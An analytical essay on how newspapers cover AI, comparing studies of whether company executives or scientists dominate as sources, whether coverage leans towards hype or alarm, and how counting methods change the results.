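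Lüders and colleagues also group sources by expertise to reinterpret the American newspaper figures that Tuasikal cites from a 2019 analysis by Chuan and colleagues. They combine researchers with other experts, such as scholars of ethics, and describe the split between companies and experts as nearly balanced. That seems generous, since companies appeared in 258 articles and the totals for the two expert groups add up to only 210, which counts any article that quoted both a researcher and an ethicist twice.

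They think the news media should offer the public a range of perspectives from people who know the subject and put the public good before their own interests. They do not think reporters should simply quote more scientists to counter the chief executives. Following the sociologist Ulrich Beck, they argue that science cannot be the sole remaining authority on risk, because decisions about AI also involve values, on which scientists have no special claim.

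Pictures give a similar impression of balance. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, tested many critics' complaint that newspapers illustrate AI with shiny robots. The study covered 818 images from 589 articles in six leading German newspapers and magazines, published in 2019 or in the year from November 2022. People made up 44% of the objects shown in the first period and 45% in the second, usually because the picture showed someone from the article. Robots fell from 16% to 7%. Scientists were the most common profession, at 19% and then 21%, with managers close behind.

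The team also grouped the images by frame, using each picture together with its headline, teaser and subtitle. The share of images framed around opportunities fell from 27% in the first period to 22% in the second, while the share framed around risks went from 22% to 21%. A new frame that gave opportunities and risks equal weight accounted for 10% of images in the second period. The only other large group in both periods showed competition between countries or companies, at 17% and then 15%. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues describe the reporting as relatively nuanced.

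Fischer and Puschmann's earlier sample of German articles looked much more positive, but half of it came from technology sites, whereas Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues used only national quality titles. Their coding was also less consistent in places, with agreement as low as 0.64 on some subject and frame categories. The balance may be more typical of the serious press than of German news in general.

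Even in those six titles, business pages carried more of the articles than any other section, with 34% in 2019 and 36% after ChatGPT's release. The arts pages came next with 18% and 19%, followed by the science pages with 14% and 12%. Articles in the business section can be critical of companies, but they are probably still about companies.

All the German evidence since ChatGPT comes from two studies by one research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and Lüders, Leidecker-Sandmann and Lehmkuhl worked on both. Independent confirmation would help, particularly from Britain, where the claim of industry dominance gained much of its support.

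In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis compared the French national press with X and Facebook from 2012 to 2022. Digital companies and the government strongly influenced the discussion, but people with other views also took part and contested it.

### Whether AI is unusual

The case for company dominance lacked a comparison with other subjects. Studies of earlier technologies provide a rough one, and they suggest that the tone of AI coverage is ordinary. In *Biotechnology and the American Media*, Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002) examined coverage in the *New York Times* and *Newsweek* from 1970 to 1999. It was overwhelmingly positive and relied heavily on frames of scientific progress and economic prospects, much like AI coverage decades later. Attention rose and fell with major scientific announcements.

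Nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of millionths of a millimetre, received even more favourable coverage. Metag and Marcinkowski (2014), in *Technophobia towards emerging technologies*, tested the old complaint that journalists are hostile to new technology. They found that coverage in German, Swiss and Austrian print media from 2000 to 2009 was very positive, with barely any criticism, and concluded that the media were, if anything, promoting new technologies.

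The Federal Institute for Risk Assessment's *Risk Perception of Nanotechnology* (2010) gives the most detailed account of who spoke. A University of Münster team co-led by Marcinkowski produced it for the institute, a German public body. The team recorded up to three main speakers in each of 1,696 articles from nine German newspapers and magazines between 2000 and 2007. Of the 2,154 speakers, 46.6% were scientists or scientific institutions, 19.6% were companies and 17.5% were journalists. The team counted journalists only if they clearly expressed an opinion of the technology, which probably explains why their share is so much lower than in AI coverage.

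Leaving journalists out makes the three studies easier to compare, though each defined a speaker in its own way:

| Study | Subject | Companies | Scientists | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zai and colleagues | AI | 36% | 31% | 9% |
| Brantner and Saurwein | Responsibility for automation | 41% | 39% | 7% |
| Federal Institute for Risk Assessment | Nanotechnology | 24% | 56% | 7% |

Companies were more prominent in coverage of AI than of nanotechnology, and scientists were much less so. But nanotechnology was mostly still in the laboratory, and the German report suggests that this accounts for much of the difference. The first speaker was a scientist in 81% of articles on basic research and a company in 4%. In articles on computing and communications uses, companies spoke first in 44% and scientists in 39%. In articles on consumer products, companies spoke first in 48% and scientists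 in 31%, though there were only 52 such articles. Companies' overall share of speakers also rose as products reached the market, from 13.9% in 2000 to 23.6% in 2007, though not steadily.

On this evidence, reporters turn to scientists while a technology is a research project and to companies once it is for sale. AI has become a consumer product on a scale that nanotechnology never reached, so a company share of a third or more roughly fits the earlier pattern. That makes the AI figures weaker evidence of newsroom bias, but they are still a concern, because a technology used by millions of people needs independent scrutiny more than one still in the laboratory.

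Peterson (1996), in *Biotechnology in the Public Eye, 1973-1994*, studied biotechnology coverage in three American news magazines and found that industry sources appeared most often, even though scientific and medical topics dominated the articles. The prominence of company sources is therefore not unique to AI, and it can occur in coverage that is mostly about science.

The German nanotechnology study also suggests that company influence is not the only reason new technologies get good press. Scientists spoke more than twice as often as companies, yet about 72% of each group rated the technology positively and about 1% rated it negatively. About 95.8% of the speakers' statements went uncontradicted. Without the company speakers, the articles would have been almost as optimistic. The scarcity of politicians is not specific to AI coverage either, since their share was similarly small in all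 three studies.

Controversy broke out once, after the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy in June 2000. Joy warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could threaten humanity, and he called for a halt to research. Dozens of articles followed, many in the arts pages, and public figures outnumbered companies among the speakers that year. The debate then faded. By 2006 the count included no public figures, and companies had reached their highest share, 29.5%.

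Nisbet and Lewenstein found decades of mostly positive coverage of biotechnology. The only departure came near the end of the period they studied, when the cloning debate of the late 1990s brought more attention to ethics and controversy. Zai and colleagues say that optimism about a technology is most common when there have been no known major accidents. The articles they studied predate ChatGPT and may also predate a similar shift in AI coverage.

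## The case that coverage leans towards alarm

AI coverage changed after ChatGPT, and some writers think critics of industry influence overlook part of that change. They argue that reporters distort AI mainly because conflict and threat attract readers. On this view, a newspaper that fills its front page with dangerous chatbots is acting in its own interest, and critics miss this when they count the executives in news stories. The complaint about alarmist coverage is older than ChatGPT. Nielsen mentions the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who years ago called AI coverage "sensationalised crap" in the *Guardian*.

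### Weiss-Blatt and the AI panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who earlier wrote a book on the backlash against social media companies, makes the fullest version of the argument in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She argues that people pay more attention to bad news than to good news, and that a sensational story takes less work than a careful one. As a result, she says, the public gets a science-fiction version of AI that either saves everyone or kills everyone, and the media have so far given much more space to the second outcome.

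Her evidence is mostly about readership. In February 2023 the *New York Times* printed the reporter Kevin Roose's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Microsoft's chief technology officer later called it one of the most-read stories in the paper's history. Steve Rose of the *Guardian* said that worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as best-case scenarios. Ian Hogarth's essay against the race to build "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared.

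All three figures measure what people read, though, and newspapers print a great deal that hardly anyone reads. Weiss-Blatt also cites more direct evidence of what they print, a study by Roe and Perkins of British headlines from early 2023. Only 13% of the 671 headlines concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. But the study didn't examine the articles, and headlines probably overstate the alarm in them because newspapers compete hardest for attention in their headlines.

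Weiss-Blatt also argues that the alarm comes from two overlapping movements. Rationalism is an online community devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruism tries to direct charity to wherever it does most good. Many people in both consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. According to Weiss-Blatt, three rich donors (Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried) made possible hundreds of organisations devoted to that threat, and reporters who quote the warnings rarely mention the movements or the money. She wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

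Those are good questions, but critics of company influence ask the same ones. Like them, Weiss-Blatt describes an organised interest that offers reporters a ready-made story, and reporters who pass it on without naming the backers. She blames a different group, but that group overlaps with the companies. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, as saying that its ideas heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. If he is right, a warning that began on LessWrong could easily reach the newspapers through a chief executive.

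Weiss-Blatt herself says the mood later shifted from threat towards opportunity, so the panic she documents belongs mainly to 2023. She has kept up the criticism. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objects that a documentary placed the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading rationalist who warns that AI could kill everyone. That is false balance only if his warnings are baseless, which is disputed.

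### An older complaint about technology reporting

Allen and Castro made a similar case about technology in general in *Why So Sad?*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. They analysed 250 articles that the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post* published between 1986 and 2013 (ITIF, 2017). Coverage was largely favourable in the 1980s and early 1990s, when much of it was about economic and military advantages, and then gradually became more negative. Civil-society groups were a large part of the change, as 46% of their claims were negative in the earlier period and 77% in the later one. Academics also moved from neutral analysis towards pointed criticism.

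Allen and Castro argue that technology had not become more dangerous in the meantime. They attribute the change to a growing number of advocacy groups and attention-seeking scholars, and to news organisations that had less time to investigate and more reason to chase clicks.

The sample is small, about nine articles a year, or three per newspaper. It also ends in 2013, before AI became a major subject, so it can support a claim about AI only by analogy.

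Its publisher, the think tank ITIF, also has an interest in the result. Gizmodo reported that four trade groups for cable, wireless, information technology and film companies gave ITIF about $828,000 between 2011 and 2014, and that Google listed ITIF among the organisations it supported. ITIF replied that no supporter provided more than a single-digit share of its budget and that donors had no say in its analysis. ITIF's *Our Supporters* now names Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. This funding does not make the figures wrong. ITIF's *A More Critical Tech Press Crucial to Technological Progress* (2017), a reply to its critics, asks reporters to test the claims of people who champion technology, including ITIF.

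ITIF says that claims about technology's benefits came more often from the private sector, and claims about its problems more often from civil society and government. If tone depends on which sources reporters choose, then the number of executives they quote matters a good deal, which does not fit well with the idea that company sources are a distraction. Civil-society groups also drove the shift towards negative coverage, but they have been scarce in AI coverage in both Indonesia and Germany.

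Allen and Castro also blame overstretched newsrooms, as Brennen did when explaining why industry led the British coverage. A reporter with an hour to write will take whatever claim arrives first, whether it promotes a product or predicts disaster.

### Measuring the turn

In 2020, Garvey and Maskal used software that scores text as positive or negative to analyse news about AI, and found no support for the claim of a negative bias. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund criticise this kind of work because nobody can see how the software reached its scores. Their result still fits the other evidence from before ChatGPT, which mostly shows positive coverage, especially of AI in medicine. In *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, 78 of 90 newspaper articles on AI in health were hopeful and four were negative.

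Ryazanov and his co-authors then looked at whether coverage changed after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before and after the release by 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. The number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842. They used a program to label the kind of situation described in each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. These "semantic frames" are much narrower than Entman's frames. The word "warned", for example, evokes a Warning frame, with slots for who warns and about what.

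The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The Warning frame tripled as a share of all frames. Two people also read 400 of the danger sentences, because a sentence about fraud might be praise for software that catches it. They found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release (35% and 31% by the two readers' counts) and about two thirds of those from after it (64% and 67.5%).

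This is good evidence that coverage on sites ordinary people read turned darker within months, but it is weaker evidence of panic. More than half of the articles still had no danger frame, and those frames included crime, weapons and deception as well as disaster. Much of the increase came from new, concrete problems that reporters had good reason to cover, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Vague talk of threats from AI looks most like Weiss-Blatt's panic, and it roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the danger sentences by one reader's count.

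References to leaders and quotations also became more common in the same months, so the darker coverage did not come from reporters giving powerful people less attention. In 18% of the Warning frames, the word "AI" was part of the description of whoever gave the warning, as in "AI pioneer warns". The program did not record how many of those people worked for the companies.

### North America and everywhere else

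In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) examine whether the gloom in AI coverage is specific to AI. They searched 12 English-language newspapers and news sites in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles from January 2022 to September 2024, and used a language model to pick out 8,924 that were actually about AI. For comparison, they took 4,000 articles that the model had rejected, 1,000 from each region. GPT-4o and Gemini then stated the moral of every article, as one might for a fable, gave a few keywords such as "risk" or "progress", and rated the article as positive, neutral or negative.

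In North America, 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But the North American press is more negative in general, and it covered AI less negatively than the comparison subjects, where 40.8% of articles were negative. The paper's coefficients imply that about 42% of the North American AI articles were neutral and 25% positive, so most of the AI coverage there was not negative.

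North American AI articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same sentiment rating, the gap fell to 5.0 points. They conclude that a general habit of negative storytelling accounts for most of the difference, and that sentiment can't explain the rest. The remaining gap was with China and India, while Middle Eastern outlets were about as cautionary as North American ones at equal sentiment.

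A larger study of American headlines also suggests that negativity is a general habit in the news. AllSides' *Research Shows News Headlines Have Gotten More Negative* describes an analysis of 23 million headlines from 47 outlets. The headlines became more negative from 2000 onwards, long before most of the outlets covered AI.

Even so, the 40.8% is less reliable than it looks. The comparison articles came from the same search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so many of them presumably mentioned AI only in passing, while others were false hits on phrases such as "Air India". The instructions that Piper and Pearman print asked the models to rate how the story portrayed AI, not how gloomy the story was. If the models did that, the 40.8% describes how AI is portrayed in stories about something else, such as an election or a strike. It would then be evidence that North American reporters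 are harsher about AI in passing than in articles devoted to it, which is nearly the opposite of the published reading. But the models may well have rated the whole story instead, particularly where AI barely appeared, and the paper doesn't establish which they did.

The fall from 15.1 to 5.0 points has a related problem. An article that warns about AI will usually get both a negative rating for its portrayal of AI and a cautionary moral, so comparing only articles with equal ratings removes some of the alarm the comparison is meant to measure. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that their analysis can't establish causation.

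A cautionary moral is also not the same as alarm. The study's list of cautionary keywords includes "trust", "responsibility" and "security", and all three could apply to a company's announcement of its responsible-AI principles. The choice of model also mattered, since the odds that GPT-4o gave an article a cautionary moral were about half of Gemini's, a difference as large as the one between North American and Indian newspapers. Each model read every article, so this shouldn't distort the comparison between regions, but it makes the absolute level of caution hard to interpret.

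The difference could also come as much from the other regions' coverage as from North America's. One of the two Chinese outlets was the state-owned *China Daily*, and a government that wants its country to lead in AI is unlikely to publish much negative coverage of it. An American editor could reasonably conclude from the figures that the other newspapers are too positive.

The pattern by industry is probably the most telling result on company influence. Within the North American coverage, AI stories about politics were the most negative, and those about media, entertainment and law also leaned negative. Stories about health care, semiconductors, retail and finance were more positive. Business coverage stayed fairly positive within a press that Piper and Pearman call cautionary.

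Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) compared coverage in 12 countries, and Piper and Pearman cite them for the finding that North American news is relatively negative. *The guarded engagement loop* summarises what appears to be the same study, reporting that most headlines worldwide were neutral and that negative ones outnumbered positive ones. Outlets in the Global North were negative about 24% of the time, while those in the Global South put more weight on innovation and less on ethics and privacy.

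### Which dangers, and whose

If reporters were simply drawn to threats, one would expect them to cover the most dramatic ones. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined which AI harms reporters covered. They collected 31,252 free online articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Using GPT-4o, they identified 12,385 articles, about 40%, that reported some harm from AI, and sorted the harms into seven categories.

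Economic, social and environmental harms, such as inequality, were the most common category in the United States, at 37.3% of the articles that reported harm. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, came next at 31.1%, and was the largest category in Britain at 38%. Failures and dangerous capabilities of the systems themselves, which include extinction, accounted for 20% in the United States. That category also includes ordinary malfunctions, so extinction had a smaller share, and Weiss-Blatt's examples, though real, are unusual even among stories about harm.

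American outlets on the left and right both printed alarming stories about AI, but fitted them to existing political disputes. Outlets on the right gave much more space to misuse and discrimination than those in the centre, but often meant governments making AI "woke" or chatbots being biased against conservatives. Outlets on the left wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. On system failures, the right worried about human extinction and the left about weak safeguards in ChatGPT.

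Earlier evidence also points to politics. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* analyzed 7,840 articles from before ChatGPT and found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative ones, mainly because they worried that AI would magnify social bias. Sentiment also became more negative after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, which was unrelated to any AI product. Company publicity seems unlikely to explain either pattern, which makes this the strongest part of the case against industry dominance.

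The prominence of misuse in the news is more ambiguous. A story about criminals who clone voices is negative about AI, but it blames the criminals. Coverage of Microsoft's chatbot Tay likewise mostly blamed Twitter users, and much of the coverage of AI's dangers since ChatGPT also blames the people who misuse the technology.

### Warnings from the people who sell it

The main reply to this position is that alarm can be good for business. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's boasts about a product's power and adds only that the power is frightening. Brian Merchant made the argument about AI early, in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), published the week Elon Musk and hundreds of researchers called for a pause in AI development. He argues that OpenAI gains if everybody believes its product could remake or destroy the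 world, because companies want to buy something that powerful.

Weiss-Blatt agrees with him. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she blames the mass media for making doom respectable, but her first example is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". She calls this marketing. She also borrows Joseph Bernstein's point that people who warned that Facebook could swing elections were telling advertisers that it could persuade anyone of anything. Since the leading critic of the panic traces some of it to a company, the complaint about industry looks much less misdirected.

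Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) extends the argument to company documents. It examines a story in the GPT-4 system card, the document in which OpenAI described the model's training and failures. OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce the events in the story, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others then repeated. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and *Quanta* suggests that a scary one is better publicity than any advertising they could buy.

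The fears have changed with the market. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, notes that Altman talked of existential risk in 2023 and that he and his peers have since moved on to job losses. Warning that software will replace office workers also promotes that software to their employers.

Another version of the argument is that the warnings are a distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies flood the debate with future risks, unlike the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer bad findings by asking for more research. In *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, a BBC article, tech leaders reply that they are only warning of an inevitable future and that safety comes first. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab (2026) reports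 that the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC she sees a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that hides environmental damage and exploited labour.

The counts only weakly support the idea of distraction. In the six countries that Allaham and colleagues studied, present and tangible harms got much more coverage than runaway machines, and in the sentences Ryazanov studied, reports of fraud grew alongside the vague threats. Bender's objection has also weakened. AI systems are far more capable than they were in 2023, and a claim that they are powerful is no longer unsubstantiated just because a company makes it.

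One difficulty for the advertising argument is that companies also spend money against alarm. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, has paid for 30 media projects on AI safety. Meanwhile, super PACs (American political committees that can spend without limit) backed by Meta and OpenAI, among others, have attacked the AI safety community as "doomers". Companies seem to dislike fear when it comes with somebody else's proposals for regulation, whereas they would welcome it from anyone if it were simply a sales pitch. OpenAI's chief executive gives warnings about AI, even as the company helps fund efforts to fight others who do.

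By the autumn of 2026 many of the warnings came from inside the laboratories. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that insiders regard the danger to civilisation as real, and that outsiders doubt them because companies that predict catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development sound like hypocrites or salesmen. But the laboratories use new models weeks before release and see the first results from training later ones months early, so much of what they warn about is still hidden from everyone else.

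Early access to models makes insiders' warnings more likely to be sincere. Someone who has used next year's model and is frightened by it has a reason to speak that has nothing to do with sales, and speaking may damage their employer. But a reporter can't try the model, and neither can a professor the reporter might call for a second opinion. So even an honest warning can leave the company as the only authority on what is coming. The story then depends on the company even more than coverage of a product launch does, since anyone can buy a released product and test it.

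### Does criticism count against influence?

Critical coverage since ChatGPT is fairly strong evidence against the claim that the press flatters AI. Whether it is also evidence against industry influence depends on where the criticism came from, and an article's tone reveals little about who prompted it or whom the reporter quoted. An article built on a chief executive's prediction of disaster takes both its news hook and its source from a company, but anyone who measured only its negative tone would count it as evidence of an independent press.

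Allaham and colleagues mention that journalists helped to expose the Dutch child benefit scandal and the failings of COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would offend again. In both cases, reporters found harm that the people running the systems had not publicised, and could show it to readers. Such coverage is evidence against company influence, but a sentiment score counts both it and Altman's "lights out for all of us" as negative.

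## Why the counts of companies and scientists disagree

British coverage in 2018 used about two company sources for every academic one. In later counts from Austria, Germany and a sample of newspapers in four countries, scientists were almost as common as company sources. Some of the difference may be real, since the studies cover different places and years. But much of it comes from the researchers' choices about what to count, whom to leave out of the total, which articles to read, and whether to class someone as a company source or a scientist.

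### One story under four methods

Suppose a firm called Northbeam launches a program that writes hospital discharge letters. A newspaper quotes the chief executive twice, once about the hour a day it will save doctors and once about the money it will save hospitals. It quotes a professor once, who says a doctor should check every letter before it goes out. The reporter adds that the program looks like one of the most useful things AI has done for patients, and mentions in passing that the health minister visited a trial ward in May.

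Brennen and Nielsen counted unique sources in the British study, so they would count two in this story, one from a company and one from a university. The chief executive's second quotation would not add to the total.

Zai and colleagues counted interpretations of AI and recorded who voiced each one. Their coders would probably file the remark about doctors' time and the reporter's verdict under progress, the remark about money under economic consequences, and the professor's advice under public accountability. That makes four interpretations, two of them from the company. If both of the chief executive's quotations had been about saving doctors' time, a coder might well have recorded them as one interpretation.

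Brantner and Saurwein counted responsibility claims, which are statements that somebody caused a problem or ought to deal with it. If a story features a company and a professor but only the professor makes such a claim, the story counts only toward scientists.

The software that Zai and colleagues ran alongside their hand count looked for names. If the article names the firm once, the chief executive twice, and the professor and the minister once each, the company gets three of the five mentions. The minister gets one, as the professor does, despite saying nothing in the article, and the reporter gets none.

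| Unit | Company | Professor | Reporter | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique sources | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| Interpretations | 50% | 25% | 25% | – |
| Responsibility claims | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Names | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The methods give even more different results when the same person is quoted in many articles. If nine more newspapers cover the launch, and each quotes the same chief executive alongside a different professor, a count of unique sources finds one company person and ten scientists. In their study of German coverage of ChatGPT and similar tools, Lüders and colleagues counted a person once for every article that quoted them, which would give ten company sources and ten scientists.

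This happens in real coverage too. Of the 1,247 appearances that Lüders and colleagues recorded, Elon Musk accounted for 33 and Sam Altman for 32, together about a sixth of the 375 appearances by company people. If each man were counted only once, the company total would fall to about 312, against 372 for scientists. Some scientists also appeared more than once, so the gap between unique people would be smaller, but repeat appearances still seem to raise the company count more than the scientist count.

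If counting unique sources works this way, it should have favoured the scientists, but the British count still found twice as many company sources, which makes that result harder to dismiss. The unit of counting matters, but its effect runs in the wrong direction to explain the disagreement on its own.

### Taking the journalists out

Leaving journalists out of the totals, as in the comparison with nanotechnology, makes it possible to add the British and German figures, because the British count of sources never included reporters and Lüders and colleagues left out the articles' own writers. Without journalists, the four-country sample has 2,561 interpretations, 916 of them from company people and 790 from scientists, and the Austrian sample has 233 responsibility claims.

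| Coverage | Unit | Companies | Scientists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2018 | Unique sources | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Four countries, 2020–2022 | Interpretations of AI | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Austria, 1991–2018 | Responsibility claims | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| Germany, 2022–2024 | Speakers per article | 30% | 30% | 40% |

In the Austrian and German rows, as in the British and four-country figures, the company share is fairly steady and the scientists' share varies. Where scientists have a larger share, the extra comes mostly from people who belong to neither group, not from companies.

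The table can't support much more than this, because even without the journalists it counts interpretations rather than people. Nobody knows how many individuals gave the 916 company interpretations or the 790 scientific ones. If executives averaged two interpretations each and scientists one and a half, about 458 executives and 527 scientists spoke, so scientists outnumbered executives. With the averages swapped, about 611 executives and 395 scientists spoke, which brings the ratio most of the way back to the British one. Both are plausible. A chief executive who talks about both the product and the market could easily give more interpretations per interview than a professor asked one technical question, but a professor may also be given more room to explain things.

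Excluding the journalists also assumes that the interpretations they wrote in their own voice did not come from companies or scientists. If only one in ten of the 4,280 journalistic interpretations repeated a company's claim without attribution, people from companies would have 1,344 interpretations to the scientists' 790, or 1.7 times as many. Nobody has measured the actual share. Reporters can also repeat scientists' claims without attribution, so the correction could be smaller, but even a little unattributed material could substantially change a gap of 126.

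The Austrian near-tie also depends on which claims are counted. Brantner and Saurwein were asking about visibility, and companies and scientists appear in the debate about equally often. But the two groups play quite different roles. Among claims about what other people should do about automation, which exclude those each group made about its own field, scientists lead by 78 to 30.

### Which articles get in

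Zai and colleagues dropped 1,006 articles, or 39%, because they did not interpret AI. Some were probably routine business news, such as a report that a software firm had opened an office, bought a rival or beaten its sales forecast. Critics have this kind of article in mind when they say that companies lead the coverage.

Discarding these articles could have had a large effect on the counts. If a third of them each quoted one company person and nobody else, adding those 335 voices to the four-country total would raise companies' share from 36% to 43% and lower scientists' share from 31% to 27%. This is only a rough indication of how much the rule might have removed, because the one-third is a guess and the calculation adds people to a count of interpretations. The people in those articles were also talking about something other than what AI is or does, so a researcher could reasonably say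 that they took no part in the debate.

The British sample may err in the opposite direction, because its stories about running shoes and similar products are likely to quote someone from a company and unlikely to quote a scientist. These stories could account for much of the gap between the 17% and 31% shares for scientists, but their effect can't be calculated from the published figures.

The German sample is even narrower. Lüders and colleagues wanted articles about text-generating AI, so they excluded those that dealt only with robots, industrial or medical AI, or image generators. That left 905 articles, and in 216 of them nobody outside the newspaper made an identifiable remark about the technology. ChatGPT also changed schools, universities and writing, so academics of every kind could comment on it from personal experience. Articles about warehouse robots would probably have quoted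 fewer professors.

The counts also depend on the period sampled, even within one study. Over the whole 17 months, company people and scientists tied at 30%, but in August 2023 company people made up 27 of the 53 speakers. A researcher who had sampled only that month would have concluded from sound data that business dominated the debate.

### What the software counted

Politicians had the largest share, 32.8%, in the automated count of the four-country sample. When journalists are excluded, the politicians' share is about 38%, compared with 24% for scientists and 22% for people from companies.

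Counting every person named, even those who offer no view of AI, favours politicians. Newspapers almost always give politicians' names and titles when they appear, and politicians appear in stories about trade, elections and war that also mention AI. An article about chip exports could name the American president six times without quoting him.

Lüders and colleagues started with similar software, which found 10,422 names in 851 articles. They then removed the names of companies and AI models, people who were mentioned but not quoted, and people who had said nothing about text-generating AI. That left 1,247 appearances, or about one for every eight names. Politicians made up 12% of these, nearly two thirds less than their share in the other study. The two studies cover different countries and years, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Most of it probably comes from reading the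 articles after the software had found the names.

Zai and colleagues also report a chi-square test that seems to show that the two counts agree. This test adds up the differences between two sets of counts and estimates how often chance alone would produce a total at least that large. They give a total of 56.2, with 7 degrees of freedom (a number that depends on how many categories the test compares) and a probability of 0.22, and conclude that the choice of method did not significantly affect which groups appeared.

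The reported chi-square of 56.2, 7 degrees of freedom and probability of 0.22 cannot all be right. With 7 degrees of freedom, a chi-square of 56.2 has a probability of about one in a billion. A probability of 0.22 would fit 49 degrees of freedom, which belongs to a table with eight rows and eight columns, but comparing eight groups under two methods needs eight rows and two columns. A common mistake would explain the mismatch, though this is a guess. If someone enters two lists of eight different numbers into statistical software and the program treats each number as its own category, the chi-square is always 56 and the probability 0.23. The test's sample size, 6,841, is also the number of hand-coded interpretations alone, so it seems to leave out the automated counts.

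The error does not affect the hand-coded shares, but it could lead a reader who trusted the test to treat the two counts as interchangeable. The hand count is much better evidence of who speaks.

### Where a company ends and a university begins

The near-tie in Germany, 375 appearances by company people and 372 by scientists, also depends on how Lüders and colleagues sorted people who could fit either group. Their codebook counts people who only do research inside a company, such as researchers at Google DeepMind, as scientists. It also counts AI developers and "AI experts" as scientists when their employer is unknown and they might be either researchers or practitioners. Coders marked these people separately to show that their research was tied to an organisation's interests, but the published results do not say how many there were. If they made up one in ten of the scientists' appearances,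 counting them as company people would give companies 412 appearances and scientists 335.

The British figure of 17% is for academics, which presumably excludes researchers at companies such as DeepMind. Part of the rise in the scientists' share between the studies may therefore come from a difference in definitions. Brantner and Saurwein grouped scientists with people from education and classified everyone by the role in which the article presented them. A professor who also worked for Google would count as a scientist if the reporter mentioned only the university.

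The company category is just as mixed. It includes firms that use AI as well as firms that sell it, and a travel agent who has tried ChatGPT on customers' emails has no obvious reason to favor OpenAI. Between July and September 2023, more than half of the business people in the German articles (32 of 61) spoke as users of the technology or as people affected by it. Over the whole period, people from AI or software companies who had practical expertise in building the systems made 241 appearances, or 19% of the total, compared with 30% for scientists. A figure like this is more relevant to concerns about the AI industry in particular than the share for business as a whole.

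Many of these scientists were not speaking as specialists in the technology, so this does not establish that scientists were ahead. Lüders and colleagues found that only 147 of the 372 appearances by scientists offered research knowledge of how the systems work. Another 92 gave ethical or social judgements, and most of the rest presumably described their own use of the tools or fell outside the categories. Among speakers with any kind of expertise, 41% knew how to build AI applications and 20% studied them.

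The 41% is generous to the companies, however, because the codebook counts the head of a software firm as an expert in developing AI unless the article makes plain that the person's career has been purely administrative. Lüders and colleagues give the example of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called AI more profound than electricity or fire. His job makes him a development expert as long as he says something else about the technology in the same article. Many chief executives of AI firms do know how the systems work, but a remark like Pichai's isn't evidence of that. Coders also agreed on expert status less often than the stricter standard requires, and Lüders and colleagues call their conclusions about it tentative.

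### The academics whom reporters mention most

Any count that sorts people into either universities or companies will misclassify those who work for both. In 2019 the British team, joined by the communication researcher Anne Schulz, tried to find out how much this matters. Their factsheet for the Reuters Institute examines which individual academics get into the news.

The researchers searched Google Scholar for people with a university email address who listed AI, machine learning or a related field as a speciality. They took the 150 most cited in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, excluding Alan Turing, who had hundreds of news mentions but died in 1954. They then counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets had mentioned each person alongside a term such as "artificial intelligence" from 1980 to September 2019. They used public information to identify who had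 a paid job at a company.

About 16% of the academics had company jobs. They received 64.8% of the news mentions and 18.3% of the academic citations. Their share of news mentions was higher in the United States, where 29 people received 71.9%, than in Britain, where 20 people received 56.6%.

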